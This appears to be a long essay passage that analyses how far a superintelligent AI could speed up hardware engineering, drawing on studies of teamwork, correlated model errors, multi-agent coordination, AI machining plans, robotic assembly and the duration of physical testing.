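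David Hugh-Jones expects progress to be slower. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), he points out that people spend years specialising because skills don't transfer easily between jobs. He suspects that AI will also have to master one field at a time, and that this might be true even of an AI smarter than any person. His evidence comes largely from people, though, and even if he is right, an AI that took five years to learn foundry work would only have to do it once, because its skills could be copied, while people have to train every new generation of moulders. The AI might still need some practice at each new foundry, because the sand and the equipment differ.

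An AI with a budget could buy the castings for an ordinary pump, so it wouldn't need the moulder's skill. It would have to acquire such skills itself if people refused to help, or if it wanted a part that no supplier knew how to make. In the second case, a human team would also have to learn how to make the part.

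## Teams and the coordination of complex projects

An AI that had learned every skill in the foundry would still have to deal with the size of a large project. Thousands of engineers at dozens of companies design the millions of parts in an airliner. Some people conclude that organised groups can do things no single mind could. Others think people form teams because each person knows little and works slowly, so a mind without those limits would hardly need a team.

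### Why engineers work in teams

An engineer who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years works about 72,000 hours in a career. A project that occupies 5,000 engineers for five years takes 45 million hours, or 625 careers, so even an engineer who knew everything couldn't do it alone at human speed.

An engineer may need ten years to become an expert in the vibration of rotating machines, and will learn little about motors or casting in that time. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge" and argues that as a field grows, people have to specialise more narrowly and rely more on each other.

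Colleagues also catch mistakes. An engineer who forgot to ask about sand in the well will probably forget again when checking her own drawings, but a colleague who has replaced worn seals may think of it. Teams also make specific people responsible for each part. If a named engineer signs for the casing, everyone knows whom to ask about it, and she has a strong reason to be careful before signing.

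### Where the parts meet

Teams split a product at its interfaces. For example, if the makers of a pump and its motor agree on the speed, power, shaft diameter and shaft height above the base, they can work for months without speaking to each other. But neither can safely change any of these alone, and a misunderstanding may not show until someone tries to join the two machines.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two teams' software used different units. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was navigating it. A Lockheed Martin program calculated the push from each small thruster firing and passed the figures to the navigators. The interface specification called for newton-seconds, but the program used pound-seconds, which are 4.45 times as large, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by that factor. After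 nine months, the orbiter passed about 57 kilometres above Mars instead of the planned 226, and the atmosphere destroyed it.

Both organisations had competent engineers, and the specification was correct. NASA's investigators found that nobody had tested the chain of software from end to end. Some navigators had noticed that the figures didn't fit the spacecraft's path, but they raised this informally and nobody resolved it.

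Keeping everyone informed gets harder as a team grows. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. Wu, Liang and Hu point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) that this is an upper limit, because most pairs never need to talk. If a manager divides 100 people into ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 495 links (10 × 45 within the groups, plus 45 between the leaders). This works well only if the product can be divided just as neatly.

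Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described a related problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Suppose ten engineers have 20 engineer-months of work left, so they will finish in two months. Their manager adds five newcomers, and each needs a month of full-time teaching from an experienced colleague. Only five people do useful work in the first month, which leaves 15 engineer-months of work for 15 people. The project still takes two months, and any extra meetings make it take longer than it would have without the newcomers.

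Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. If the ten engineers had 60 engineer-months of work left, the same five newcomers would cut the remaining time from six months to about four and two-thirds. Newcomers also do less harm if their work is separate from everyone else's. In a later computer model of software projects by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always delay it further.

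### Ten thousand decisions

Some people argue that a complex product involves too many decisions for one mind to get right. Suppose a project needs 10,000 decisions, a designer gets each one right 99.99% of the time, and a single error ruins the product. If errors are independent, the chance of making none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Reviewers make a sound product much more likely. If they catch 90% of the errors, each decision has only a 0.001% chance of leaving an error in the design, and the chance of a sound product rises to about 90%. If they catch half, the chance of a sound product rises to about 61%. An organisation that checks its members' work well can therefore be far more reliable than any of them.

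A better designer could achieve the same without reviewers. A designer who made one mistake per million decisions would have about a 99% chance of getting all 10,000 right. For a product that required a million decisions, that chance would fall back to 37%. A superintelligence that designed more complex products might therefore need checks as much as people do. The calculation also exaggerates the danger for both people and AI, since many design errors do no harm and tests reveal others.

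### Colleagues who are copies

A superintelligence would have less use for most of what a team provides. By Bostrom's definition, it would already know more than the specialists in practically every field. With enough computing power, it could get more working hours by running faster or running copies of itself. A new copy could start with everything the original remembered, so it wouldn't need the month of teaching in the Brooks's law example. Fifteen such workers would finish the 20 engineer-months in 40 days. They also wouldn't retire and take their knowledge with them, as the makers of Fogbank did.

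Checking is different, because a copy may overlook whatever the original overlooked. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of errors. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 99%, and adding the second reviewer raises the chance of a sound product from 90% to 99%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 90%. And if every copy misses the same 5% of errors, even a thousand copies can't raise the chance above about 95%.

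Today's models share many of their mistakes, even when different companies make them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their answers multiplies the typical error by

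√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*).

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 would reduce the error by only 8%, compared with 32% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

Consulting several copies of one model removes some errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied rough numerical estimates, separates the part of an error that changes each time the same model answers from the part that stays the same. The changing parts were almost unrelated, so averaging many answers would cancel them out. The constant part is the same in every copy, and other models largely shared it too, with a correlation of 0.83 across 15 models, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme questions.

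Voting also works less well when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no simple way to tell which one. In engineering, an automatic check or a physical test can often identify the one good design among 15, so shared errors matter most where no such check exists.

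*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when they were both wrong. Those models had probably learned from much of the same text, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for a superintelligence. A superintelligence could reduce shared errors by giving its reviewers different information and methods, or by using models with different training. It could also ask people, but they would help only where they noticed something it had missed.

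### How groups of agents do today

A superintelligence made of many cooperating copies would also have to divide the work, which current agents often do badly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven multi-agent systems, which failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Human experts read 150 records of the agents' work and identified 14 kinds of failure, which the researchers grouped into poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They argue that better organisation would help more than better models alone. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs and found that a sample of 50 was enough to reveal every broad type of failure. If the same few problems recur, developers can probably train agents to avoid many of them.

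Whether AI agents work better in a group than alone depends largely on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in groups of up to four agents. The study compared 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, and gave groups and single agents the same total computing budget. On average, groups scored 0.3% lower than single agents, but the results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

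Groups of agents did best at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. They did worst at making objects in the computer game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory. The group used much of its budget on messages.

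Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding more agents tended to worsen results. The threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explained less than half of the variation in the results. The equal budgets also limit the comparison with engineering companies, which add staff to get more work done, not to divide a fixed number of hours among more people.

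Two other studies looked at agents that work on the same code at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to a program and can send each other messages. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. Messages reduced the number of directly conflicting edits but didn't make the agents succeed more often. Agents left questions unanswered, failed to do what they had promised and misjudged what their partners were doing.

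*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and 155 pairs of jobs. In some pairs, the agents' work had to fit together at a shared interface. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a different kind of data. In other pairs, both agents had to change the same code in ways that clashed, although a combined solution existed. This table compares single agents with groups in all three studies. The figures for Mediratta and colleagues are for Claude Opus 4.8.

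| Study and task | Success alone | Success in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: financial analysis | 35% | 55–63% |
| Kim and colleagues: repairing software | 52% | 44–51% |
| Kim and colleagues: making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17–35% |
| Khatua and colleagues: two features | about 50% | 25% |
| Mediratta and colleagues: shared interface | 86% | 57% |
| Mediratta and colleagues: clashing changes | 62% | 16% |

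In the group results from Mediratta and colleagues, neither agent knew the other existed, and two people would also do badly under those conditions. But telling the agents about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subject, then read the messages too late or didn't do what they had agreed. A single agent that could run the tests while it worked solved 98% of the clashing pairs and all the others, so automatic checks helped far more than a second agent did.

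More agents also use more tokens. Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 and found that each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight. The total kept rising, though, so this doesn't show that eight agents are the best number for a project. They then organised agents like a surgical team, as Brooks had recommended, with specialists working under one coordinator. This team did about as well as other agent systems that used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

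None of these studies seems to have given the same tasks to human teams, so they don't show that people coordinate better. The agents also worked entirely on computers, so they never had to build anything physical or wait for parts. Larger groups of agents have done well at some problems. Mediratta and colleagues mention searches for mathematical proofs, where the agents knew they shared a goal and a program could check the result. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* reported that OpenAI had demonstrated the model coordinating several agents over long periods. The article also warned that the extra work of coordinating can cancel the gains on tightly linked tasks such as planning.

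### People, pairs and AI at Procter & Gamble

Another way to find out what a team contributes is to test whether AI can replace a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) did this at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. In 2024, employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own parts of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Experts then scored the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced.

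The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.37 means that the average person working alone with AI did better than about 64% of those who worked alone without it.

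In the study, one person with AI did at least about as well as two people without it. AI also seems to have supplied some of the missing expertise. Without it, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. When both groups had AI, pairs did almost no better than individuals. The difference between pairs with and without AI could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that AI improved the pairs' work.

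This is good evidence that an early AI model could replace some of what a colleague does at the concept stage. It is much weaker evidence about large engineering projects, because the participants worked for one day, alone or in pairs, and nobody had to build what they proposed. AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, not their ability to choose between them, and a bad choice is expensive when the next step is to order castings. The researchers also cite a laboratory experiment in which teams did worse with AI, even though it was better than people at the task, because trust and coordination suffered. A human team using AI may therefore compete less well with a superintelligent AI than the quality of its tools would suggest.

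### Advantage or remedy

The main argument for teamwork as a human advantage is that people differ. They have different training and experience, so they make different mistakes. They also want different things. A machinist objects to a part that is hard to make because he will have to make it, and a service engineer objects to a seal that she can't reach. Copies of one AI with one goal might agree too easily. Large companies also hold unwritten knowledge that no single member has, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can do much better than trained people working in such teams.

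Almost every reason for having a team comes from a limit on what one person can do. People specialise because learning takes years, and they hold meetings because they can't copy what they know into a colleague's head. Dividing the work this way leads to misunderstandings like the one that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. It sometimes also makes the product worse, because an interface that is convenient for two departments may not be the best one for the machine. For example, a single designer could mount a pump's impeller directly on the motor's shaft and leave out the coupling between them.

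Adam Grosser of the MIT Mobility Initiative expects human teams to shrink for similar reasons. In *The Intelligent Workflow* (Grosser, 2025), he predicts that a single engineer will direct many agents and spend most of the time setting requirements and judging results. The paper relies mainly on interviews, so it is better evidence of what some engineers and company leaders expect than of what has happened. Grosser also warns that faster design makes it easier to build on a false assumption, and that a company may become unable to explain why its product is safe. However intelligent the designer is, regulators and courts will still want a person or company they can hold responsible. A few people could fill that role, but they would have to understand the design well enough to know what they were approving.

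Teamwork looks much more like a way to work around human limits than an advantage that AI couldn't match. The poor results of today's agent groups don't change this conclusion much, because a superintelligence could do tightly linked work as a single agent and use copies only for work that is easy to divide. It should also be better at cooperating than current models, since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills.

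The need for independent checks is the exception, because it applies to any designer that makes mistakes. A thousand copies of an AI that all assume the water is clean would approve the same seal, so their agreement would not be an independent check. A differently trained model, a simulation that someone else has validated, a measurement, or a question to the person who looks after the well could provide one without a human team.

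## Manufacture and assembly

A design that passes every check on a computer still has to be manufactured and assembled. Today's models often leave out information that a workshop needs, or specify shapes it can't make. A more capable designer could avoid most of these mistakes. But no designer can make every part come out exactly the right size, and robots in late 2026 can't reliably assemble products they haven't handled before. For now, an AI would mostly have to pay people to build its designs.

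### From CAD file to finished bracket

Suppose the pump's motor bracket is a block of aluminium 120 millimetres long, 80 wide and 40 high, with a pocket in the top and bolt holes through the bottom. The CAD file describes this shape but not how to make it. A machinist works that out with CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software, which produces the instructions for a computer-controlled milling machine.

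The machinist first picks the stock, the piece of metal to cut the bracket from. A block 5 millimetres larger than the bracket in each direction leaves a little metal to remove on every side. The drawing has to name the exact alloy, because aluminium alloys differ a lot in strength and price.

The vice that clamps the block covers part of its sides, so the machinist has to turn the block over at least once to reach everything. Each time, the machinist has to position the block again and may be off by a few hundredths of a millimetre. If the machine drills the bolt holes from one side and cuts the pocket from the other, this error shifts the holes relative to the pocket, even if the machine makes both perfectly.

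Milling cutters are round, so a cutter 10 millimetres across leaves a 5-millimetre radius in each inside corner of the pocket. A thinner cutter leaves a smaller radius but bends more. For a given sideways force,

bending ∝ length³ / diameter⁴,

so a 4-millimetre cutter bends about 39 times as much as a 10-millimetre one of the same length (2.5⁴ ≈ 39). The machinist would have to take much lighter cuts, which makes tight corners expensive.

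The CAM software then calculates the cutting path. Usually the path has the cutter remove most of the metal quickly and leave a thin layer for a slower finishing pass. The machinist checks that neither the cutter nor its holder will hit the bracket or the vice. Finally, an inspector measures the finished part with hand tools or a machine that touches it at many points with a probe.

A valid CAD model can still be impossible to mill. If the designer drew the pocket with perfectly sharp inside corners, the CAD system would accept the shape because it is a proper solid, but no milling cutter could produce those corners. Arutz Sheva's *מהשרטוט לחלק הראשון*, a guide for product developers, describes other problems. Thin walls can vibrate during cutting, and deep pockets need long, slow tools. Some designers also ask for high accuracy on every dimension to be safe, which raises the price without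 improving the part. Online machining services already use software to flag many such features when a customer uploads a file, so an AI should learn to avoid them fairly easily.

Missing information is harder to catch. Hackaday's *Lessons Learned After A Head-First Dive Into Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) describes how Simon Berens raised money online to have a Chinese manufacturer make 500 very bright lamps. When he visited the factory, he found that the heatsink was completely wrong because of a misunderstanding. The internal cables were also the wrong length because nobody had specified one. The control knobs scraped because the drawings didn't include tolerances, and this was discovered only when customers reported it. The factory then fixed the knobs within days.

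A superintelligence would be much less likely than human engineers to leave out a cable length. It would still need someone to send it photographs and measurements of the first heatsink the factory makes, because the factory might not follow the drawing, even if the drawing is complete.

### Ten parts in a row

Parts can all match their drawings and still not fit together. Suppose ten spacers sit side by side on a shaft, and the drawing allows each to be up to 0.1 millimetres thicker or thinner than its nominal thickness. If all ten are as thick as the drawing allows, the row is 1 millimetre too long.

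This is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because thick spacers will usually be offset by thin ones. Engineers can estimate the combined tolerance as

*T* = *t* √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *t* is the tolerance of each part, *n* is the number of parts and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two. With no correlation, *T* is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32 millimetres. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.1 × √(10 + 90 × 0.3), or about 0.61. With a correlation of 1, it is the full 1.0.

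Rows can exceed the two middle figures. If the errors follow a bell curve and 99.7% of spacers are within 0.1 millimetres, then 99.7% of rows will be within *T*. If the housing has room for a row up to 0.4 millimetres too long, about 1 row in 13,000 won't fit when the errors are independent, and about 1 in 40 won't fit when their correlation is 0.3.

Correlated errors are common, because a worn cutter or a warm afternoon can affect a whole batch. A designer can't determine the correlation from a drawing, so someone has to measure spacers from the machine that will make them. The factory could then stock the last spacer in several thicknesses and pick whichever fits. An AI with the measured thickness of every spacer could also choose sets of ten whose errors cancel. Manufacturers already match parts like this for some precision products. If someone measured the parts, a superintelligence might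 do it more cheaply and more often.

### Losing information in both directions

Tolerance errors are one example in a broader argument by Christian Keil in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part* (2026). Keil expects superhuman hardware engineers soon, perhaps very soon. But he thinks they will still have a lot to do once they can produce a good design on the first try, because information gets lost in moving between the digital and physical worlds. He compares making an object from a design to writing data, and measuring the object to reading it back.

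Keil describes several levels of difficulty in "writing". The easiest is buying ready-made parts that work together, but even this can go wrong. In 2006, SpaceX delayed a test of its Falcon 1 rocket on a Pacific island because it needed a small capacitor that was only available about 6,000 miles away. Custom parts are harder, because each machinist's choice of stock, clamping and tools causes some variation. In a complex assembly these variations add up, and the work of different teams and outside suppliers has to arrive at the right time.

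Inspecting the bracket shows how "reading" can lose information. If the bracket is 5 degrees warmer than it should be, it will measure about 0.014 millimetres too long. A probe that touches it at 50 points will miss a scratch between them and can't detect a hollow inside the metal.

Keil writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in hardware companies and would gain if manufacturing skill stayed valuable. His examples are ordinary, though, and most engineers would recognise them.

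How much missing information limits a superintelligence depends on why it is missing. The lamp's designer could have specified the tolerances but didn't. If an AI both designed a part and wrote the instructions for the milling machine, there would be no handover in which the tolerances could be lost. But nobody knows in advance where a particular casting will have a hollow. The AI would have to measure the casting, or design the pump so that a small hollow did no harm.

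### Planning the cuts

Language models did badly at this planning in 2025. Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, asked leading models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype parts for rocket engines, considered the job routine.

Most models couldn't even describe the part from the pictures. They missed flat surfaces and invented holes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about a quarter of its attempts, but its plans wouldn't have worked. For example, it proposed clamping one end of the part, cutting some features, then rotating the clamp and part together to drill a hole near the clamped end. The clamp would still have covered the spot to be drilled.

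The part was also more than ten times as long as it was wide, so it would bend or vibrate under the cutter. Gemini didn't point this out. When Karvonen asked about vibration, it suggested the textbook remedy, pressing a support against the free end, which could have bowed the soft brass. Karvonen would instead start with a rod four times as thick and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the part. Machinists learn this from mentors, and it contradicts the usual advice to take several light cuts.

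OpenAI's o3, released a few days later, saw the part more accurately but still made impossible plans. One plan was to grip 2.2 inches of the part in a clamp and then trim the part to a length of 2.0 inches, which would have put the cut inside the clamp.

Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded the company Amodo, describes a similar test of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. The models planned how to make two lathe parts, and each plan was marked on 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. A plan usually needed a perfect score to work, because one mistake tends to ruin the steps that follow. The models sometimes got a perfect score on the easier part but never on the harder one.

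The models usually put the steps in the right order, though, and they never accepted a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 millimetres for holding it and cutting it off. Asking the models to review their own plans didn't improve the scores, which fits the earlier point that a copy of a model tends to overlook what the original overlooked.

The two tests used different parts, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of Karvonen's test with models from late 2026. In both tests, the models mainly had to write a plan. CAM software can simulate the cutting and detect collisions, so an agent that used it should be able to notice when a drill would hit a clamp. Vibration is harder to predict, because it depends on the particular machine and how firmly it holds the part. Andy suspects that machine shops have an enormous amount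 of useful training data on their computers, in the form of drawings stored with the instructions machinists used to make the parts.

### Designs that were built

OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it presented the small voice-controlled device mentioned earlier, which Astra had designed. People use it to talk to Codex, the company's programming agent. Two employees ran the project on the side to see whether the model could design a product without people editing its work directly. According to Diario TI, Astra set the functional requirements, designed the case and its internal supports, chose the components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the software. The design took less than a week, and a contractor delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

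The design needed rounds of revision to address tolerances, assembly and the manufacturer's limits. Infobae's *OpenAI logra que GPT-6 y Astra diseñen un dispositivo funcional* (2026) says OpenAI's engineers made the revisions, while Diario TI doesn't say who did. The engineers may have corrected the files themselves, and so supplied knowledge that the model lacked, or they may have only passed on the contractor's complaints for Astra to fix, in which case the AI did the whole job but needed more than one attempt.

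Either way, a week is fast for work that normally involves an industrial designer, a mechanical engineer, an electronics engineer and a programmer. But the device is small and simple, and nobody gave a human team the same task for comparison.

In *Hardware Rich Development* (2026), Quilter, which sells software for laying out circuit boards, describes recreating an 843-component computer based on NXP's i.MX 8M Mini processor. Quilter says the computer booted Linux on the first attempt and that people spent about 39 hours on the layout, compared with the 428 hours professional designers had quoted.

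Starting an operating system is a demanding test because one bad memory connection can prevent it. Quilter also stresses in *Beyond parity geometry in AI and superhuman engineering* that its software checks whether each track can carry its current without overheating. But Quilter ran the test itself, and its software didn't have to decide what the circuit should do because Quilter was recreating an existing computer.

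In June 2024, the British firm Airborne Engineering test-fired a 3D-printed copper rocket engine designed by Noyron, a program from the Dubai company LEAP 71. The engine, which has a thrust of about half a tonne, completed a 12-second burn. Noyron, which is not a language model, generates an engine's geometry from a specification, using formulas and design rules that engineers have written into it as code. The test showed that such a program can design a working engine, but a 12-second burn is little evidence of how long the engine would last or whether it is better than one designed by a human team.

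### What robots can assemble

Factories have used robots for decades. A welding robot on a car production line is reliable because parts always arrive in the same position. But a robot building a new product has to handle unfamiliar parts and recover when one jams. CUNY's *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026) reports that manufacturers generally prefer machines built for one task to the general-purpose humanoids that attract technology investors.

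*LABIT* (2026) divides the assembly of an industrial product into 59 basic operations. A conventional controller, which adjusts the robot's movements according to the forces it measures, succeeded on average at 82.3% of insertions and 80% of screwing operations, but it failed every attempt to turn the housing module over.

If a product needs ten operations and each succeeds 80% of the time, only about 11% of products will come out right. With up to three independent attempts at each operation, about 92% would. But attempts may not be independent, because a part that has jammed once may jam again or be damaged.

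Tight fits are especially difficult. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) trained a robot to put pegs of different shapes into holes with various clearances. One of the three versions only imitated human demonstrations. The other two also practised the insertion, and one of these had touch sensing.

| Clearance | Imitation only | With practice | With practice and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 76% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
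| 0.25 mm | 24% | 79% | 79% |
| 0.05 mm | 0% | 52% | 67% |

Touch probably helps because the gripper and the part block the camera's view of the hole at the last moment. In *ReTac-ACT* (2026), a robot with both vision and touch succeeded 80% of the time at a clearance of 0.1 millimetres, while two comparison methods succeeded 15% and 0% of the time.

A robot trained to assemble one product must also be able to assemble the next. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) tested robotic insertion on 100 different assemblies. Systems trained separately for each assembly succeeded about 80% of the time. A single system trained on 90 of them succeeded 55% of the time on those and up to 56% on assemblies it hadn't seen. It is encouraging that the system did as well on new assemblies as on familiar ones, but the researchers expect success to level off at about this rate even with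 training on more assemblies of the same kind.

General-purpose language models are improving quickly at controlling robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that models moving a simulated arm directly completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, even though the simulation paused while they thought. They did much better when they supervised a neural network already trained to move the arm. Two months later, OpenAI's Astra model surprised many roboticists. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Understanding Robots) describes it using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra still had to pause for seconds between movements.

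Astra also briefly led a robotics benchmark called RoboDojo, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributes this largely to the many tasks that needed general knowledge. It did very well at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but badly at tasks that required precision. Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026) reports a success rate of only 10% on a puzzle that required careful control of contact and force. OpenAI is now hiring people to design robot parts and collect data from real robots.

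By late November, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 71.0 out of 100 on a benchmark with a simulated humanoid, compared with 46.1 for the September version. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that grasping remained the main problem. None of the nine models got any laundry into a washing machine, and those that got a box onto a shelf always did so by pressing it between the robot's palms instead of gripping it.

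Some of the slowness comes from the software between the model and the robot. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software cut Astra's typical time to stand three bottles upright from 16.6 minutes to 4 and raised its successes from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Astra was still far slower than a person, and each attempt cost nearly $13 in computing.

A superintelligence could also make assembly easier by changing the product. If the designer widens the mouth of a hole by a millimetre, a peg will slide in even when the robot starts slightly off centre. The pump's bearing has to go onto a shaft that is slightly too big for it. Heating the bearing by 80 degrees widens its 35-millimetre bore by about 0.034 millimetres, so it slips on easily.

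Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect the parts of a car or satellite, are still difficult for machines to assemble. Black explains in *Senra Systems* that people make them by hand because the wires are floppy and each design may be made only in small numbers. He runs a company that makes harnesses, so he has an interest in the value of skilled workers. He is probably right about the present, but a superintelligence might replace some harnesses with rigid circuit boards that a machine could make.

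### Building through contractors

An AI with money but no robots could pay factories to build its designs. Many circuit-board factories and machine shops take orders online and will build from files without knowing who designed the product. Pueyo's *Hardware Is Software* describes how the engineer Casey Handmer asked Claude to design a circuit board that could detect his heartbeat by radar. Claude designed the board and wrote its software, and Handmer says the finished device can also tell when he is typing. Pueyo assumes that Handmer sent the files to a commercial board maker. Pueyo has invested in Handmer's company, and he reports no independent measurements of how well the device works.

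An AI could also supervise workers from photographs. Epoch AI deliberately made mistakes while assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture, then gave models 60 photographs and the official instructions. ITHome's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* reports that Astra was right 80% of the time, up from 28% for the best model of November 2025. It took about three minutes per photograph, fast enough to check a finished step but too slow to stop a worker about to make a mistake. A photograph also can't show whether a bolt is tight, so the worker would need to measure that with a torque wrench.

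Skilled contractors don't always give reliable answers, either. IBTimes UK's *What Nine Mold Iterations Taught Gavin Yuan About Foundry Engineering* describes an aluminium housing that needed an original mould and eight reworks. Yuan consulted textbooks and six other foundries and got conflicting advice. The article is a flattering business profile, but the difficulty it describes is common. A superintelligence might have needed fewer moulds, but it would still have needed another casting to confirm that it was right.

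Getting a design right in fewer attempts saves the most time when each attempt is slow. iTnews' *From Deep Tech Breakthrough to Production*, which promotes a parts supplier, reports that the Moku:Pro, an electronic measuring instrument, took three design iterations, with prototype cycles of up to six months each. An AI that needed only one iteration might have saved up to a year. It would save much less time on the pump's bracket, which a machine shop can remake in a few days.

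## Physical testing and the pace of development

A superintelligence might design a pump in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait eleven months for an 8,000-hour endurance test. Waits like this are probably the best reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring very fast physical progress. Some can't be shortened, but others are mostly time spent on building, repairs and decisions. A designer can also sometimes avoid the slowest tests.

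### What takes the time

Metal that survives one load may crack after millions of repetitions, a process engineers call fatigue. The pump's shaft bends with every turn, about 1.4 billion times in 8,000 hours. A laboratory can vibrate a small sample of the same steel 20,000 times a second and reach that number in under 20 hours. But the sample may heat up, and water has less time to corrode it between loads, so the result might be wrong for a wet shaft.

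Creep, the slow stretching of a hot part under a steady load, can take years, as can corrosion, and creep is hard to speed up in tests. Concrete hardens gradually, and builders usually judge its strength 28 days after pouring it. Large forgings and electrical transformers can take more than a year to arrive, and a new factory often takes several years to build. Regulators then need time to review the evidence.

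Idaho National Laboratory and its partners spent about 12 years and $15 million getting Alloy 617, a nickel alloy for very hot nuclear reactors, into the American reactor design code. The code now allows 100,000 hours of use, or more than 11 years, at up to about 950°C. Engineers commonly extrapolate creep results to three to five times the length of the longest test, so the longest tests would have needed about two to four years. Much of the remaining time presumably went on other tests, analysis, committee approval and waiting for money.

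GE first ran its GE9X aircraft engine on the ground in April 2016, and American regulators certified it in September 2020. According to GE, nine test engines ran for just under 5,000 hours in total, or about 23 days each. The central endurance test in the American rules requires only 150 hours of running. Most of the four and a half years therefore went on building engines, taking them apart, inspecting them and fixing problems, such as a compressor part that wore faster than expected in 2019. A superintelligence with good robots could do much of that work faster.

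### A limit on the speed-up

If an AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest limits the gain. Let *p* be the share of the schedule spent thinking, *s* how many times faster the thinking becomes, and *r* how many times faster everything else becomes. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*p*/*s* + (1 − *p*)/*r*).

If thinking takes 60% of the schedule and becomes 100 times faster, while nothing else changes, the project finishes 1 / (0.006 + 0.4), or about 2.5, times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that. If the other 40% also takes half as long, the project finishes 1 / (0.006 + 0.2), or about 4.9, times faster. OpenAI faced the same limit with Jalapeño, because a factory still had to make it.

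The formula assumes that the project still needs the same tests. Suppose a human team goes through five rounds, each with six months of design and four months of building and testing, for a total of 50 months. An AI that does the design work 100 times faster would cut this to about 20 months. If it also needs only two rounds, the project takes about eight months, roughly six times faster than the human team. Once design is this fast, avoiding a failed prototype saves much more time than speeding up the design work further.

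### Amodei's account

Amodei's essay makes a broader version of this argument. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would limit them. He applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring another pilot, and a project waiting for a test result may likewise gain little from more intelligence.

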